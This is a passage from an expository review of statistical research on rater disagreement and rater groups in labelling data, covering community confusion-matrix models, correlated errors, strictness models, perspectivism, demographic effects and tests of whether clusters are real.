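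In that experiment the researchers supplied the suggestions. Undisclosed AI use is harder to measure, and the recent figures concern writing more than labelling. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about crowd workers who hand in AI-written text. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers, 44 had noticed AI use. Fourteen of those 44 named close similarity between different workers' answers as a sign, and 28 named suspicious speed. A flag or a pass has no prose style, so speed may be the only one of these clues available to researchers who collect labels.

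If a quarter of a crowd used one model to label its cases, those raters would probably form a group. The group would also be likely to reappear with each new batch of cases, because its labels would come from the same model. Raters who used different models might still group together. On the New York quotations, GPT-4's tags overlapped more with those of Llama, Meta's model, than with the unaided crowd's. The F1 score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, was 0.62 between the two models and 0.47 between GPT-4 and the crowd.

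### Communities with the same bias

Raters who do the work themselves can still make regular mistakes. A confusion matrix describes one rater's errors in a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the rater might give. Each cell holds the probability that the rater gives the column's label to a case whose true label is the row's, so a perfect rater has 1s on the diagonal.

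Estimating such a matrix takes many labels, and most crowd workers give few. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014), in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, get round this by assuming that workers belong to a small number of communities, each with its own matrix. For each true label $c$, community $m$ has a list of scores $s^{(m)}_c$, one for each label a worker might give. A worker $k$ in that community has scores close to these, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

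$$s^{(k)}_c \sim N\!\left(s^{(m)}_c,\ \nu^{-1} I\right), \qquad \pi^{(k)}_c = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(s^{(k)}_c\right)$$

Here $\pi^{(k)}_c$ is the row of worker $k$'s matrix for true label $c$, and $\nu$ controls how closely workers resemble their community. Venanzi and colleagues set $\nu$ to 100, which gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.1. If the community gives the correct label 80% of the time, a worker whose score for that label is 0.1 higher would give it about 82% of the time. The model therefore initially assumes that members of a community are nearly alike, and it takes evidence from a worker's own labels to move that worker's estimate away from the community's.

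Each item $i$ has exactly one true label, $t_i$. Worker $k$ gives it label $j$ with the probability in row $t_i$, column $j$ of the worker's matrix. An algorithm infers the true labels, the matrices and each worker's community together, using only the workers' labels. It also chooses the number of communities by trying several and keeping the one that makes the observed labels most probable.

Venanzi and colleagues tested the model on 1,367,889 labels from 3,948 workers. In two of the four collections, workers compared two lists of search suggestions, or two pages of search results, and chose the first, the second or neither. In the third, they judged the sentiment of tweets about the weather, and in the fourth they marked whether search suggestions contained adult material. Some items also had reference labels, which came from highly trained editors in every collection except the tweets.

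The model helped most when labels were scarce. Its largest leads in accuracy over the next best method were 8.4% on search results, 7.5% on pairs of suggestion lists, 3.9% on adult material and 2.7% on tweets. When the researchers used every label on the items with reference answers, its lead shrank or disappeared. An otherwise similar model without communities was slightly ahead on both search comparisons (0.987 against 0.974 on suggestion lists, 0.720 against 0.711 on results) and behind on the other two.

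So the gains are stronger evidence that pooling workers helps than that workers fall into distinct groups. In the tutorial *Communities of workers*, Winn fits a very similar model to tweet labels and finds almost the same accuracy with one, two or three communities. With three, the largest community (842 workers) tended to mislabel tweets as neutral, and the smallest (385) tended to mislabel them as unrelated. Winn suggests showing workers examples of tweets that people get wrong, perhaps with different training for each community, which is how one would correct a shared mistake.

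Venanzi and colleagues' model placed 4% of the search-result workers in an accurate community and 15% in a mostly accurate one. Another 47% nearly always chose one page or the other, and 34% nearly always chose neither.

A community in this sense is not always a rater group, because its members share a pattern of errors but may err on different cases. Suppose that three workers err independently on yes/no cases, and that two of them are right 70% of the time and the third 95%. The first two agree with each other on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, but each agrees with the third on 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%. Clustering by agreement would therefore put each of them nearer to the third worker than to the other, even though the two belong to the same community. The workers who always answered "neither" agree with one another almost perfectly, so they would form a rater group as well as a community.

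### Errors that fall on the same cases

Models of this kind assume that once the true label is fixed, one worker's slip makes another's no more likely. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, argue that real workers' labels are more closely connected than that. Their model keeps one true label per item but divides the items with the same true label into subtypes. *Leveraging Instance Features for Label Aggregation in Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) gives the idea as a formula. For items whose true label is $k$, the probability of a whole row of answers $y_1, \dots, y_L$ from $L$ workers is approximately

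$$P(y_1, \dots, y_L \mid k) \approx \sum_{m} \pi_{km} \prod_{j=1}^{L} v_{jkm}(y_j)$$

where $\pi_{km}$ is the share of those items that belong to subtype $m$, and $v_{jkm}(y)$ is the probability that worker $j$ gives the answer $y$ to an item of that subtype. Within a subtype the workers err independently. Across the whole class they don't, because a hard subtype is often hard for everyone.

Suppose half of all violations are plain and half are subtle, and each rater flags 95% of the plain ones and 25% of the subtle ones. Each rater then flags 60% of all violations. If the errors were independent across all violations, three raters would all miss the same violation 0.4³ or 6.4% of the time. If they are independent only within each subtype, all three miss it (0.05³ + 0.75³)/2 or about 21% of the time. Three people can thus agree on a wrong answer fairly often without having talked to each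 other or formed any view of the provision. This weakens the argument that slips cannot explain agreement because different people slip on different cases.

Li and colleagues compared their model with ten benchmark methods on 17 real datasets, and theirs had the highest mean accuracy. This result is indirect but fairly broad evidence that crowd workers' errors coincide.

The subtypes also suggest another explanation for the two-camp table on medical advice. Suppose the drafters meant to prohibit both replies about the user's own condition and replies that name a dose. Then all six replies violate the provision. Raters 1 to 3 catch one subtype and miss the other, and raters 4 to 6 do the reverse. The table is then fully consistent with one true label per reply, with each camp making half of the mistakes.

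Nguyen and colleagues also look for kinds of case, but within each worker's labels rather than by grouping workers. Their method estimates the true label of each word in a text (part of a name, or not) and each worker's confusion matrix, and sorts each worker's labels by the true label and the label given. It then clusters the words in each of these sets by simple features, such as capital letters, punctuation and part of speech. Besides the nationality words, one worker's missed names included a cluster with punctuation, such as "S&P", and a cluster in capitals, such as "GMT". On 37,660 words, estimating the labels and clusters together reproduced the clusters found with expert labels slightly better than estimating the labels first and then the clusters (F1 scores of 87.6 and 85.3 out of 100).

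Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the clusters help people understand a worker. They showed 111 people examples of what one worker had got right and wrong, and asked which of two new words that worker had mislabelled. People who saw a plain list of examples picked correctly 51.8% of the time, and people who saw the clusters 61.6%. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). The test also used only the eight most predictable workers, with five of the most predictable questions for each, because preliminary trials had shown that the full task was too hard. Clusters of errors can therefore make a worker's habits somewhat easier to see in favourable conditions. Finding a shared mistake would still require checking whether the same cluster appeared for several workers.

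### Reading each rater's rules off the labels

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, go further and try to recover the rules a rater applied. They separate three sources of disagreement, which correspond closely to the three views of rater groups. Operational failure means that raters misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, policy ambiguity means that the wording leaves room for interpretation, and value pluralism means that people differ about what is harmful. They add that the line between ambiguity and pluralism is often blurred, because clarifying a vague policy usually involves choosing between values.

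Their method begins with a list of safety-related words and phrases that GPT-4o drew from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and chatbot replies with safety labels. Merging similar entries left 483 concepts, including weaponry, drug acquisition and evasion techniques. Another model marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. The marks are meant to record what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful, so that any difference between two raters' rules comes from how they judge the same facts.

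For each rater, an algorithm then searches for a short set of rules that predicts the rater's labels from the concepts. Each rule flags texts that contain a particular concept or combination of concepts, and a text that triggers no rule counts as safe. The rules for GPT-4o, for example, flag any text that contains weaponry, or both substances and drug consumption methods. A second version gives each concept a weight of zero or more and flags a text when the weights of the concepts it contains add up to a set threshold.

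On BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, the rules predicted between 71% and 83% of five AI raters' labels. They were worse at identifying flagged texts, catching 47% of those flagged by Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model. Oesterling and colleagues also had GPT-4o edit flagged texts to remove the concepts behind the flag, then checked whether the rater passed them. The rater's new label usually matched the prediction, although some edits only added a note that the text was fictional.

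They also created two raters with known policies. Both were GPT-4o, with "Alice" instructed to treat content about weapons as safe and "Bob" instructed to treat content about drugs as safe. The fitted rules recovered this difference. Every feature that appeared only in Alice's rules concerned drugs, and every feature that appeared only in Bob's concerned weapons. The result is consistent with the greeble experiment, but the case was easy because both raters were consistent and each exempted a whole topic.

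The human data were harder. They came from DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which users try to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. Each of 123 people rated every conversation, giving 43,050 overall judgments, and safety experts supplied reference labels. Raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's last reply, so a safe refusal of a vile request should pass. Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to each rater's labels and to the experts' labels, then looked for rules that were found for a rater but not for the experts. They report three patterns.

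Some raters flagged conversations in which the user behaved badly and the chatbot replied safely, evidently because they were judging the whole conversation. Oesterling and colleagues class this as an operational failure. It is a clear example of a shared misreading because the habit is consistent and the task instructions rule it out.

Other raters flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, because they saw letting an ugly remark go by as accepting it. The experts had passed such replies, but Oesterling and colleagues think the raters have a point, since the policy is unclear on whether deflecting is enough. They say the same of a third pattern, flagging replies that ask the user a follow-up question about a harmful topic, since such a question can be a harmless sign of confusion or an invitation to continue.

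Oesterling and colleagues fitted these rules to each rater separately and refer to "some annotators" without counting how many shared each pattern. For their example conversations, they give the share of all raters who chose "unsafe" for any reason. The study therefore shows that individual raters had each habit, but not that the raters who judged whole conversations formed a group, or how large any such group was. Careless raters may also have influenced some of the rules. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which describes the collection, lists 19 of the 123 raters as unreliable, partly because of how long they took, and the total of 43,050 includes their labels. By design, the comparison lists only a rater's extra reasons to flag, so it would miss a shared mistake that led people to pass unsafe replies.

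The labels alone did not show which of the three habits was a failure and which two were ambiguities. In the fitted rules, all three appear as reasons to flag that the experts did not share. Oesterling and colleagues could tell them apart because they knew what the raters had been asked to do. They acknowledge that their models show who disagrees about what, "but not why".

The instructions are less helpful in another case from the same study. In one of the BeaverTails items that divided the AI raters almost evenly, a user asks how to give someone Covid and the reply explains how to avoid spreading it. Oesterling and colleagues again treat disagreement over safe replies to unsafe requests as an operational failure. But by their description, they asked the AI raters only to classify a text as safe or unsafe. If that text included the request, the raters had no instruction to ignore it when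 judging the reply.

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority label within groups defined by age, gender, education and ethnicity. To check whether a difference between two groups' rules was real, they took the conversations that group A found unsafe and group B found safe, and computed the share in which a rule unique to A applied and no rule common to both did. For most pairs of groups, the unique rules accounted for some of the disagreement. One rule found for millennials but not for older raters covered replies that respond kindly to a false claim and then change the subject. In the example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later asks whether they have seen Mount Everest. Oesterling and colleagues present this as a difference in values, although it is close to the habit of flagging deflections that they attribute to an ambiguous policy. They claim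 no causal link between a rater's demographic group and the rater's values.

### Models that allow only one truth

On the schools-of-thought view, most of the models above cannot show that a provision supports two labels for the same case, because they assume every case has one true label.

A model with one true label per reply and a confusion matrix for each rater can fit the two-camp table perfectly in two ways. It can take the labels of raters 1 to 3 as the truth, which makes raters 4 to 6 wrong about every reply, or it can do the reverse. Such models usually start from the assumption that most workers do better than chance, so if a seventh rater sides with the first three, the model favours the larger camp. It correctly divides the raters based on their labels, but its verdict that four are reliable and three get every reply wrong comes from the assumption. Majority voting, which according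 to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) still predominates in practice, makes the same assumption with a simpler method.

Better accuracy doesn't answer the objection, because accuracy is measured against reference labels that people wrote. In Venanzi and colleagues' search tasks, editors wrote those labels using the same interface as the crowd. When the question is which of two pages of results is preferable, the editors' answers are also preferences, though perhaps better informed. About four in five workers on that task were grouped into communities that the researchers call biased. Many of them may have clicked without looking. But answering "neither" unless one page is clearly better makes sense as a reading of "preferable", and so does picking a page on the slightest difference.

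Dropping the assumption of a single truth also has a drawback. A model that allows several truths, if applied to the DICES labels, could have grouped the raters who judged whole conversations as another school of thought with its own consistent rule. An analyst would then have had to check the task instructions to learn that these raters had judged the wrong thing.

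## The view that rater groups differ in strictness or values

The schools-of-thought view and the shared-mistake view both explain a rater group by how its members understood the provision. A third view explains it by tendencies the members had before they read it. Some people are strict, and some object more to insults to religion than to swearing. They carry these tendencies from one rule to the next, so the same people should fall into the same group whether the rule concerns medical advice, hate speech or weapons.

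The argument for this view is that no written rule settles every case. A clause on medical advice might cover diagnoses and doses but not a user's question about whether a cough sounds serious. Raters then use their own habits and values to decide whether a borderline reply is bad enough to flag. Better wording can reduce the number of borderline cases but can't eliminate them, so the same groups should reappear under almost any wording, though fewer cases would reveal them.

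### One number for each rater

In the simplest version of this view, raters differ only in strictness, their general tendency to find violations. A common model gives each case one number and each rater another, and adds them:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i + s_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that rater $j$ flags case $i$, $\theta_i$ is the severity of the case and $s_j$ is the strictness of the rater. The left side is the log-odds of a flag, which is 0 when a flag and a pass are equally likely. One extra unit of strictness multiplies the odds of a flag by about 2.7 on every case. For a lenient rater and a strict one, the model gives these probabilities of a flag:

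| | Mild case ($\theta$ = −2) | Borderline case ($\theta$ = 0) | Serious case ($\theta$ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater ($s$ = −1.5) | 3% | 18% | 62% |
| Strict rater ($s$ = 1.5) | 38% | 82% | 97% |

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of the three kinds of case. Two lenient raters will agree about 72% of the time, as will two strict ones, but a lenient and a strict rater will agree only 51% of the time. Clustering on percent agreement would find two groups, even though all the raters understand the provision in the same way. Cohen's kappa adjusts for how often each rater flags cases, which removes part of the effect, but it is still 0.31 within each group and 0.18 between them.

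A difference in strictness mainly affects how raters label borderline cases. If clearer wording moved the severity of every case to −5 or 5, the lenient and the strict rater would agree about 97% of the time. A rewrite can therefore hide a difference in strictness without changing how strict either rater is.

A single strictness score per rater also cannot produce the two-camp table on medical advice, where all six raters flag three replies each. If raters differed only in strictness, the strict rater would flag everything the lenient one flags, and more. So this view has to explain the two camps by a difference in values. In the model by Welinder and colleagues, a rater's threshold corresponds to strictness, and the direction of the rater's vector represents what the rater pays attention to. A rater whose direction stayed the same across rules would have something like a value.

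### Examiners and their types

Language testers have good reason to measure strictness, because a candidate who draws a harsh examiner may fail through bad luck. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, analysed the marking of a test of German for foreign learners. The analysis used many-facet Rasch measurement, which extends the model above by adding numbers for the candidate's ability and the difficulty of each criterion. The raters differed strongly in strictness and were fairly consistent in their overall ratings, as this view predicts.

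Eckes also found that the raters were substantially less consistent across the writing criteria, and across the speaking tasks, than across candidates. An examiner who is hard on one candidate is likely to be hard on the next, but an examiner who is hard on grammar is not as likely to be hard on structure. Criteria in a marking scheme are the closest thing in language testing to the provisions of a guideline.

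In *Rater Types in Writing Performance Assessments* (2008), Eckes sorted raters into types that interpret and use the same criteria differently. One way to find such types is to have examiners score invented candidates, each with a set profile of strengths and weaknesses, and then estimate how much weight each examiner gives to each criterion. Clustering examiners by these weights groups them by which criteria they value, regardless of how strict they are overall.

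Much of this research concerns grades on a scale. Compliance labels look more like the task in Eckes (2020), *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, where raters follow a written scoring guide and mark short answers as correct or incorrect. Eckes again uses a Rasch-type model, and analyses accuracy as well as severity. Separating the two is useful for rater groups too, because a rater can differ from colleagues by being either harsh or inaccurate.

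### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

If training and shared instructions could remove differences between raters, specialists should agree closely. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that four AI models had written to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice cases, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm.

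Agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. When Raters A and C disagreed, A usually scored higher. A's score was higher in 52% of comparisons, lower in 15%, and equal in 33%.

The largest gap was on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", where A averaged 3.8 and C averaged 2.1. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

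In interviews after the ratings, A reported first asking whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead a person to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. When rating boundaries, C gave a high score only if a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts hold different but defensible clinical frameworks, and that further calibration would not resolve the disagreement.

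This is strong evidence that careful, trained people can differ systematically, but weaker evidence that rewording would not help. The two standards on boundaries are readings of the same line in the rubric, and each is definite enough to settle most cases. Adding one sentence on whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI would probably bring the scores much closer together. Jafari and colleagues say adjudication would require one expert to abandon a clinical philosophy, but people can apply rules they disagree with, as judges and referees do. C could score by A's standard without adopting A's view of therapy.

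Strictness explains less of the pattern than it seems to. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, yet they take C's high scores on severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78 on average) to mean that C saw more harm. If they are right about those scores, C was the harshest judge throughout. If 5 meant "best" on those factors too, C thought the replies were nearly harmless but badly lacking in boundaries and empathy, and no single number could describe C's strictness. The 52% figure can't be used to tell which reading is right, because it pools scores on which a higher number may mean opposite things.

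The study also did not find groups of raters. Its three psychiatrists each had a different outlook, and none of them rated the same reply twice, so the researchers could not measure how consistent each one was. The interviews also took place after the scoring, and people may describe their past choices as more systematic than they were.

### What a rater meant to say

Measuring consistency within one person matters because it helps to distinguish a settled view from a slip. *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, by Chew, Eckman and colleagues, contains a statistical framework for doing so. It borrows from survey research, where a person's answer is a true value plus error. For labelling, each rater may have a true value of their own. Rater $i$'s label for case $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on five quantities:

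$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

The sum $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$ is the label the rater intends, where $\mu_j$ is the interpretation that raters share and $\delta_{ij}$ is this rater's stable departure from it. The other terms affect how reliably the rater expresses that intention: the difficulty of the case ($\beta_j$), the rater's lasting tendencies across cases, including strictness ($\rho_i$), and passing causes such as tiredness ($\sigma_{ijt}$).

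Chew and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people judging whether remarks are offensive. If one person thinks "You're being ridiculous" is offensive and the other doesn't, and both stick to their answers, they differ in $\delta$. If both think sarcasm is offensive but one regularly misses it in "Whatever you say, boss", that person has a lasting tendency to err, which belongs in $\rho$.

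In an application of the framework to 500 pairs of sentences, four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later the same four judged whether the labels and explanations were valid, without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejected their own earlier label had made an error by their own standard.

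The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. That number is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. However, annotators were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on ambiguous items (an odds ratio of 0.68), so they seem to have stood by interpretations that others did not share.

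The second round also allowed a test of whether particular annotators side with one another. The probability that judge $k$ accepts annotator $i$'s label for item $j$ depends on the annotator, the judge, the item and the particular pairing of annotator and judge:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(V_{kij}=1) = \alpha + u_i + u_k + u_j + u_{ik}$$

If items account for most of the variation, disagreement comes mainly from hard cases and a single shared truth is plausible. If annotators and pairings account for most of it, people hold different standards. The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for annotators. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than one shared truth.

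Judges account for about half of the total, which mostly reflects how readily each person accepted other people's labels, so the result supports the strictness explanation. Pairings, which would reveal groups with a shared interpretation, account for about a tenth. That may be an overestimate, because the 16 pairings of four annotators and four judges include each person judging their own work, and people tend to accept reasoning they recognise as their own. Four people are also too few to estimate such variances well. Chew and colleagues add that two annotators can side with each other because they share a shortcut or learned from the same examples, so the pattern is evidence of different interpretations but doesn't prove them.

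### Keeping the minority's labels

If raters can legitimately intend different labels, a developer who keeps only the majority's answer discards legitimate opinions. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) propose an alternative they call perspectivism. They reject the assumption that the aggregated label is correct, and advocate methods that preserve differing opinions and include them in the reference data. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* distinguishes weak perspectivism, which only collects and analyses every rater's labels, from strong perspectivism, which also uses them to train or test models.

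This view is most convincing when the question is about the rater's own reaction, such as whether a joke is ironic. Applying a provision instead means judging whether its text forbids something. A rater who flags a reply only because they dislike it has answered a different question, and the developer loses little by overruling them. But many provisions depend on words such as "harmful" or "offensive", which raters can't apply without drawing on values. Oesterling and colleagues found that clarifying such a policy usually means choosing between values.

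Perspectivists have looked for groups using only the labels. Fell, Akhtar and Basile (2021), in *Mining Annotator Perspectives from Hate Speech Corpora*, found groups of annotators in English and Italian data that they describe as more sensitive to xenophobia, islamophobia or homophobia. Such a group is strict about one kind of content, which falls between being strict in general and reading the guideline differently. Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, also cluster annotators by behaviour, without using personal data, and then check what the members of each cluster have in common.

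Lo and Basile (2023) give the fullest account of such groups in *Hierarchical Clustering of Label-based Annotator Representations for Mining Perspectives*. They used 3,000 pairs of online posts and replies that 74 people from five English-speaking countries had labelled as ironic or not. They defined the distance between two annotators as 1 minus their Krippendorff's alpha. They then applied hierarchical clustering with Ward's method, which starts with every annotator alone and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at a chosen height gives a set of groups. They compared several numbers of groups on two measures of how compact and separate the groups were, and chose five.

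| Group | Annotators | Share of labels that were "ironic" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 17.1% |
| 1 | 12 | 43.6% |
| 2 | 19 | 31.9% |
| 3 | 15 | 44.7% |
| 4 | 10 | 19.8% |

The groups differ greatly in how often their members label texts ironic, as we would expect if strictness had sorted them. But strictness doesn't explain why groups 1 and 3 are separate, or groups 0 and 4, since the two rates in each pair are nearly the same. These divisions might reflect different ideas of irony, or they might be noise. Each annotator labelled only about 200 texts, so two annotators had about ten in common on average, and an alpha based on ten texts is very unreliable.

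Gaps in the table were another problem. Lo and Basile set alpha to 0 for 82 pairs of annotators with no texts in common. In another 158 pairs, the annotators agreed perfectly but alpha was undefined, as kappa is when two careless raters pass everything. Lo and Basile set alpha to 1 for these pairs, the value for perfect agreement.

The researchers compared the groups with the annotators' gender, nationality and generation. On the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better than chance, the scores were 0.030 for gender, −0.007 for nationality and −0.002 for generation. A different way of representing the annotators gave 0.104 for nationality. But that method codes a missing label as zeros, so annotators may look alike partly because they labelled the same texts.

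### Better predictions from grouped raters

Belay and colleagues tested grouping on a much larger scale, with 40 datasets in 18 languages covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Their method has three steps:

1. Use 1 minus Cohen's kappa as the distance between annotators, and the smallest number of labels per text as the number of groups, as in the earlier example of Nigerian Pidgin. If a text can have several labels, Jaccard similarity replaces kappa. It is the number of labels both people chose divided by the number that either chose. Belay and colleagues prefer an odd number of groups, so that a vote between groups is less likely to tie.
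2. Run k-means on the distances. This algorithm assigns each annotator to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats. It needs positions, so presumably each annotator's row of distances serves as one.
3. Give each text one label per group, normally the majority label within it, and train a model on these group labels. A majority vote over the groups' predicted labels gives the final answer.

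They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages a model's scores across labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. A model with a separate output for each group did best on 18 datasets, one that predicted all the groups' labels together did best on 14, and one trained on majority labels did best on three.

Most of these comparisons don't test the effect of grouping. In 25 of the datasets, the same few people had labelled every text, so each annotator counted as a group. For the other 15, which did involve clustering, Belay and colleagues compared an ensemble of group models with one model per annotator. The ensemble did better on 11 and worse on four. It also did better than majority-vote training on 11, though not all the same ones.

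One of the largest gains was on Nigerian Pidgin posts, where the score rose from 24.0 with one model per annotator to 51.4 with grouped annotators. Belay and colleagues point to the amount of data as the reason. One of the 11 annotators provided 46% of the labels and another provided 4%, so some individual models had very little training data. Pooling annotators gives each model more examples even if the groups are arbitrary. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the gain depends on who is grouped with whom, but Belay and colleagues report none.

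Belay and colleagues also scored every method by how well it predicted the majority label, so a model that preserved a minority's view perfectly would score no better for it. Better scores show that grouping can be an efficient way to use scarce labels, but not that a group's members share a reading or values. Belay and colleagues assume that they do when they argue that two people who give the same label share a perspective, but two strict people, or two careless ones, would also give the same label.

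### Demographics explain little

If groups reflect who the raters are, one might expect age, gender or politics to predict them. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, examined eight safety datasets that included such information. For ratings on a scale, their base model is the strictness model in another form:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

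The rating $H_{ij}$ that rater $i$ gives to item $j$ is the sum of an average level, a number $u_i$ for the rater, a number for the item and an error. The variance of $u_i$ measures how much raters differ in general strictness. Saakyan and colleagues added the rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to this model and measured how far that variance fell. They then did the same with the rater's cultural zone, a grouping of countries based on an international survey of values.

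Both additions improved the model significantly in six of the eight datasets, but each reduced the variance between raters by only about 5% on average. About 95% of the difference in strictness therefore remains among people of similar background. The largest drop was 18%, for cultural zones in a dataset on stereotypes in AI-generated images. Raters from each culture judged their own set of items in that dataset, so the effect of culture is hard to separate from the effect of the items.

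Small average effects can hide large ones on particular topics. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants by their values and looked for items that probably only one quadrant would consider unsafe. Roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets qualified, or about 3% with a stricter threshold. For example, none of the eight raters from secular countries that value self-expression found a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church offensive, while all five from more traditional countries that also value self-expression did. In the same dataset, 289 items were probably unsafe only to raters from traditional countries focused on survival, and 126 only to those from secular, self-expressive countries. Each group objected to items that the other accepted, so strictness alone can't explain the pattern, although some items will have met the threshold by chance.

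Political groups resemble rater groups even less. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) divided agreement within a group by agreement between its members and everyone else. A value above 1 means people agree more with their own group. On comments about US news videos, the value was 1.19 for Democrats and 0.90 for Republicans, who agreed slightly more with outsiders than with one another. On a second dataset of toxic comments, the values were 1.10 and 0.78. The values for smaller groups could cross 1 between datasets, as when Democratic men went from 1.15 to 0.64. Grouping these raters by party would miss most of the structure in their labels.

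Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier work by Jiang, Orlikowski, Davani and others, some of it from 2025, which found that rater-specific behaviour or moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories do. This supports the view that people bring lasting differences to the task, and it is a reason to group raters by their labels instead of their backgrounds. But a rater's past labels would also predict their future ones if they had settled on one reading of one question and kept to it.

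To tell these apart, researchers need the same raters to apply different rules. Two of the studies above come close to this, and neither found that the differences between raters stayed the same. Eckes's examiners were less consistent across criteria than across candidates. The psychiatrists used one rubric for all eight factors, yet the gap between A's and C's average scores ranged from 0.41 to 1.69 points across factors.

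## Whether the groups are really in the data

The schools-of-thought, shared-mistake and strictness-or-values views all explain why raters fall into groups, so all three require groups that exist before anyone runs a clustering algorithm. Clustering alone cannot show that such groups exist, because it divides any set of raters, including one in which opinion shifts gradually from person to person.

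### Cutting a smooth range into types

The k-means algorithm needs the number of groups, $K$, in advance. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, writes the quantity that it tries to make small as

$$Q(c_1,\dots,c_K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}\lVert X_i - c_k\rVert^2$$

where $X_i$ is the position of rater $i$ and $c_k$ is the centre of group $k$. This is the average squared distance from a rater to the nearest centre. An extra centre can never increase it, so no result of the calculation amounts to "these raters form no groups".

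Suppose 100 raters are evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 1. A rater's position might be how much weight they give to a named dose under the invented rule on medical advice. K-means with two groups cuts the line at 0.5. The raters at 0.49 and 0.51 land in different groups although they hardly differ, while those at 0.01 and 0.49 land in the same one. Two groups account for 75% of the variance between raters, three for 89% and five for 96%, even though the raters form no separate groups, because $K$ equal pieces of an evenly filled line always account for $1 - 1/K^2$. An editor who looked for the reading behind each half would be trying to explain a boundary that k-means created.

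The usual ways of picking $K$ do not prevent this. Belay and colleagues base it on the number of labels per case, which has nothing to do with how opinions are distributed. Tian and Zhu's model infers $K$, but the tolerance they set by hand affects how finely the model would divide such a line.

### Comparing the table with shuffled copies

An analyst can check for structure by comparing the real label table with tables that have none but resemble it in other ways. The strictest common version keeps the number of flags in every row and every column:

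1. Cluster the raters and record how much more they agree within groups than between them.
2. Pick two raters and two cases at random. If one rater flags only the first case and the other flags only the second, swap the flags and passes in those four cells. Repeat this many times.
3. Cluster the shuffled table in exactly the same way and record the same figure.
4. Do this for perhaps 1,000 shuffled tables, and count how many of them score at least as well as the real one.

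The two small tables on medical advice show the effect. There are exactly 297,200 tables of six raters and six replies with three flags in every row and column. In the two-camp table, six pairs of raters have identical rows. Only 200 of the 297,200 tables have that many, about 1 in 1,500. In the mixed table, no two raters have identical rows, so every shuffled table has at least as many identical pairs.

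The shuffle needs to preserve both row and column totals. If it ignored the column totals, raters would look surprisingly similar whenever some cases are plain violations that everybody flags. If it ignored the row totals, it would erase the difference between strict and lenient raters, so a simple difference in strictness in the real data would look like a discovery. The version von Luxburg describes, which scrambles each dimension of the data separately, has this second fault when the dimensions are cases.

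Keeping both totals also gives the test a precise meaning. If raters differ only in strictness and cases only in severity, as in the additive model that uses $\theta_i$ and $s_j$, the probability of a whole table is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \theta_i\, r_i + \sum_j s_j\, c_j\Big)$$

where $r_i$ is the number of flags on case $i$ and $c_j$ the number that rater $j$ gives. The individual cells have dropped out, so all tables with the same totals are equally likely. A real table that beats nearly all of its shuffled copies therefore has more in it than strictness and severity. The extra structure need not be groups, however. Raters spread evenly along the line about doses would beat the shuffled copies too, because neighbours on the line agree more than strangers do.

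If the table has gaps, the swaps have to stay among filled cells. Otherwise the shuffled tables would differ from the real one in which raters labelled which items.

### Resampling the raters and the cases

A group that depends on two or three raters, or on a handful of odd cases, is weak evidence of a rival reading. In *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability* (2007), Hennig tests each group separately for this kind of instability, because one clustering can contain both very stable and very unstable groups.

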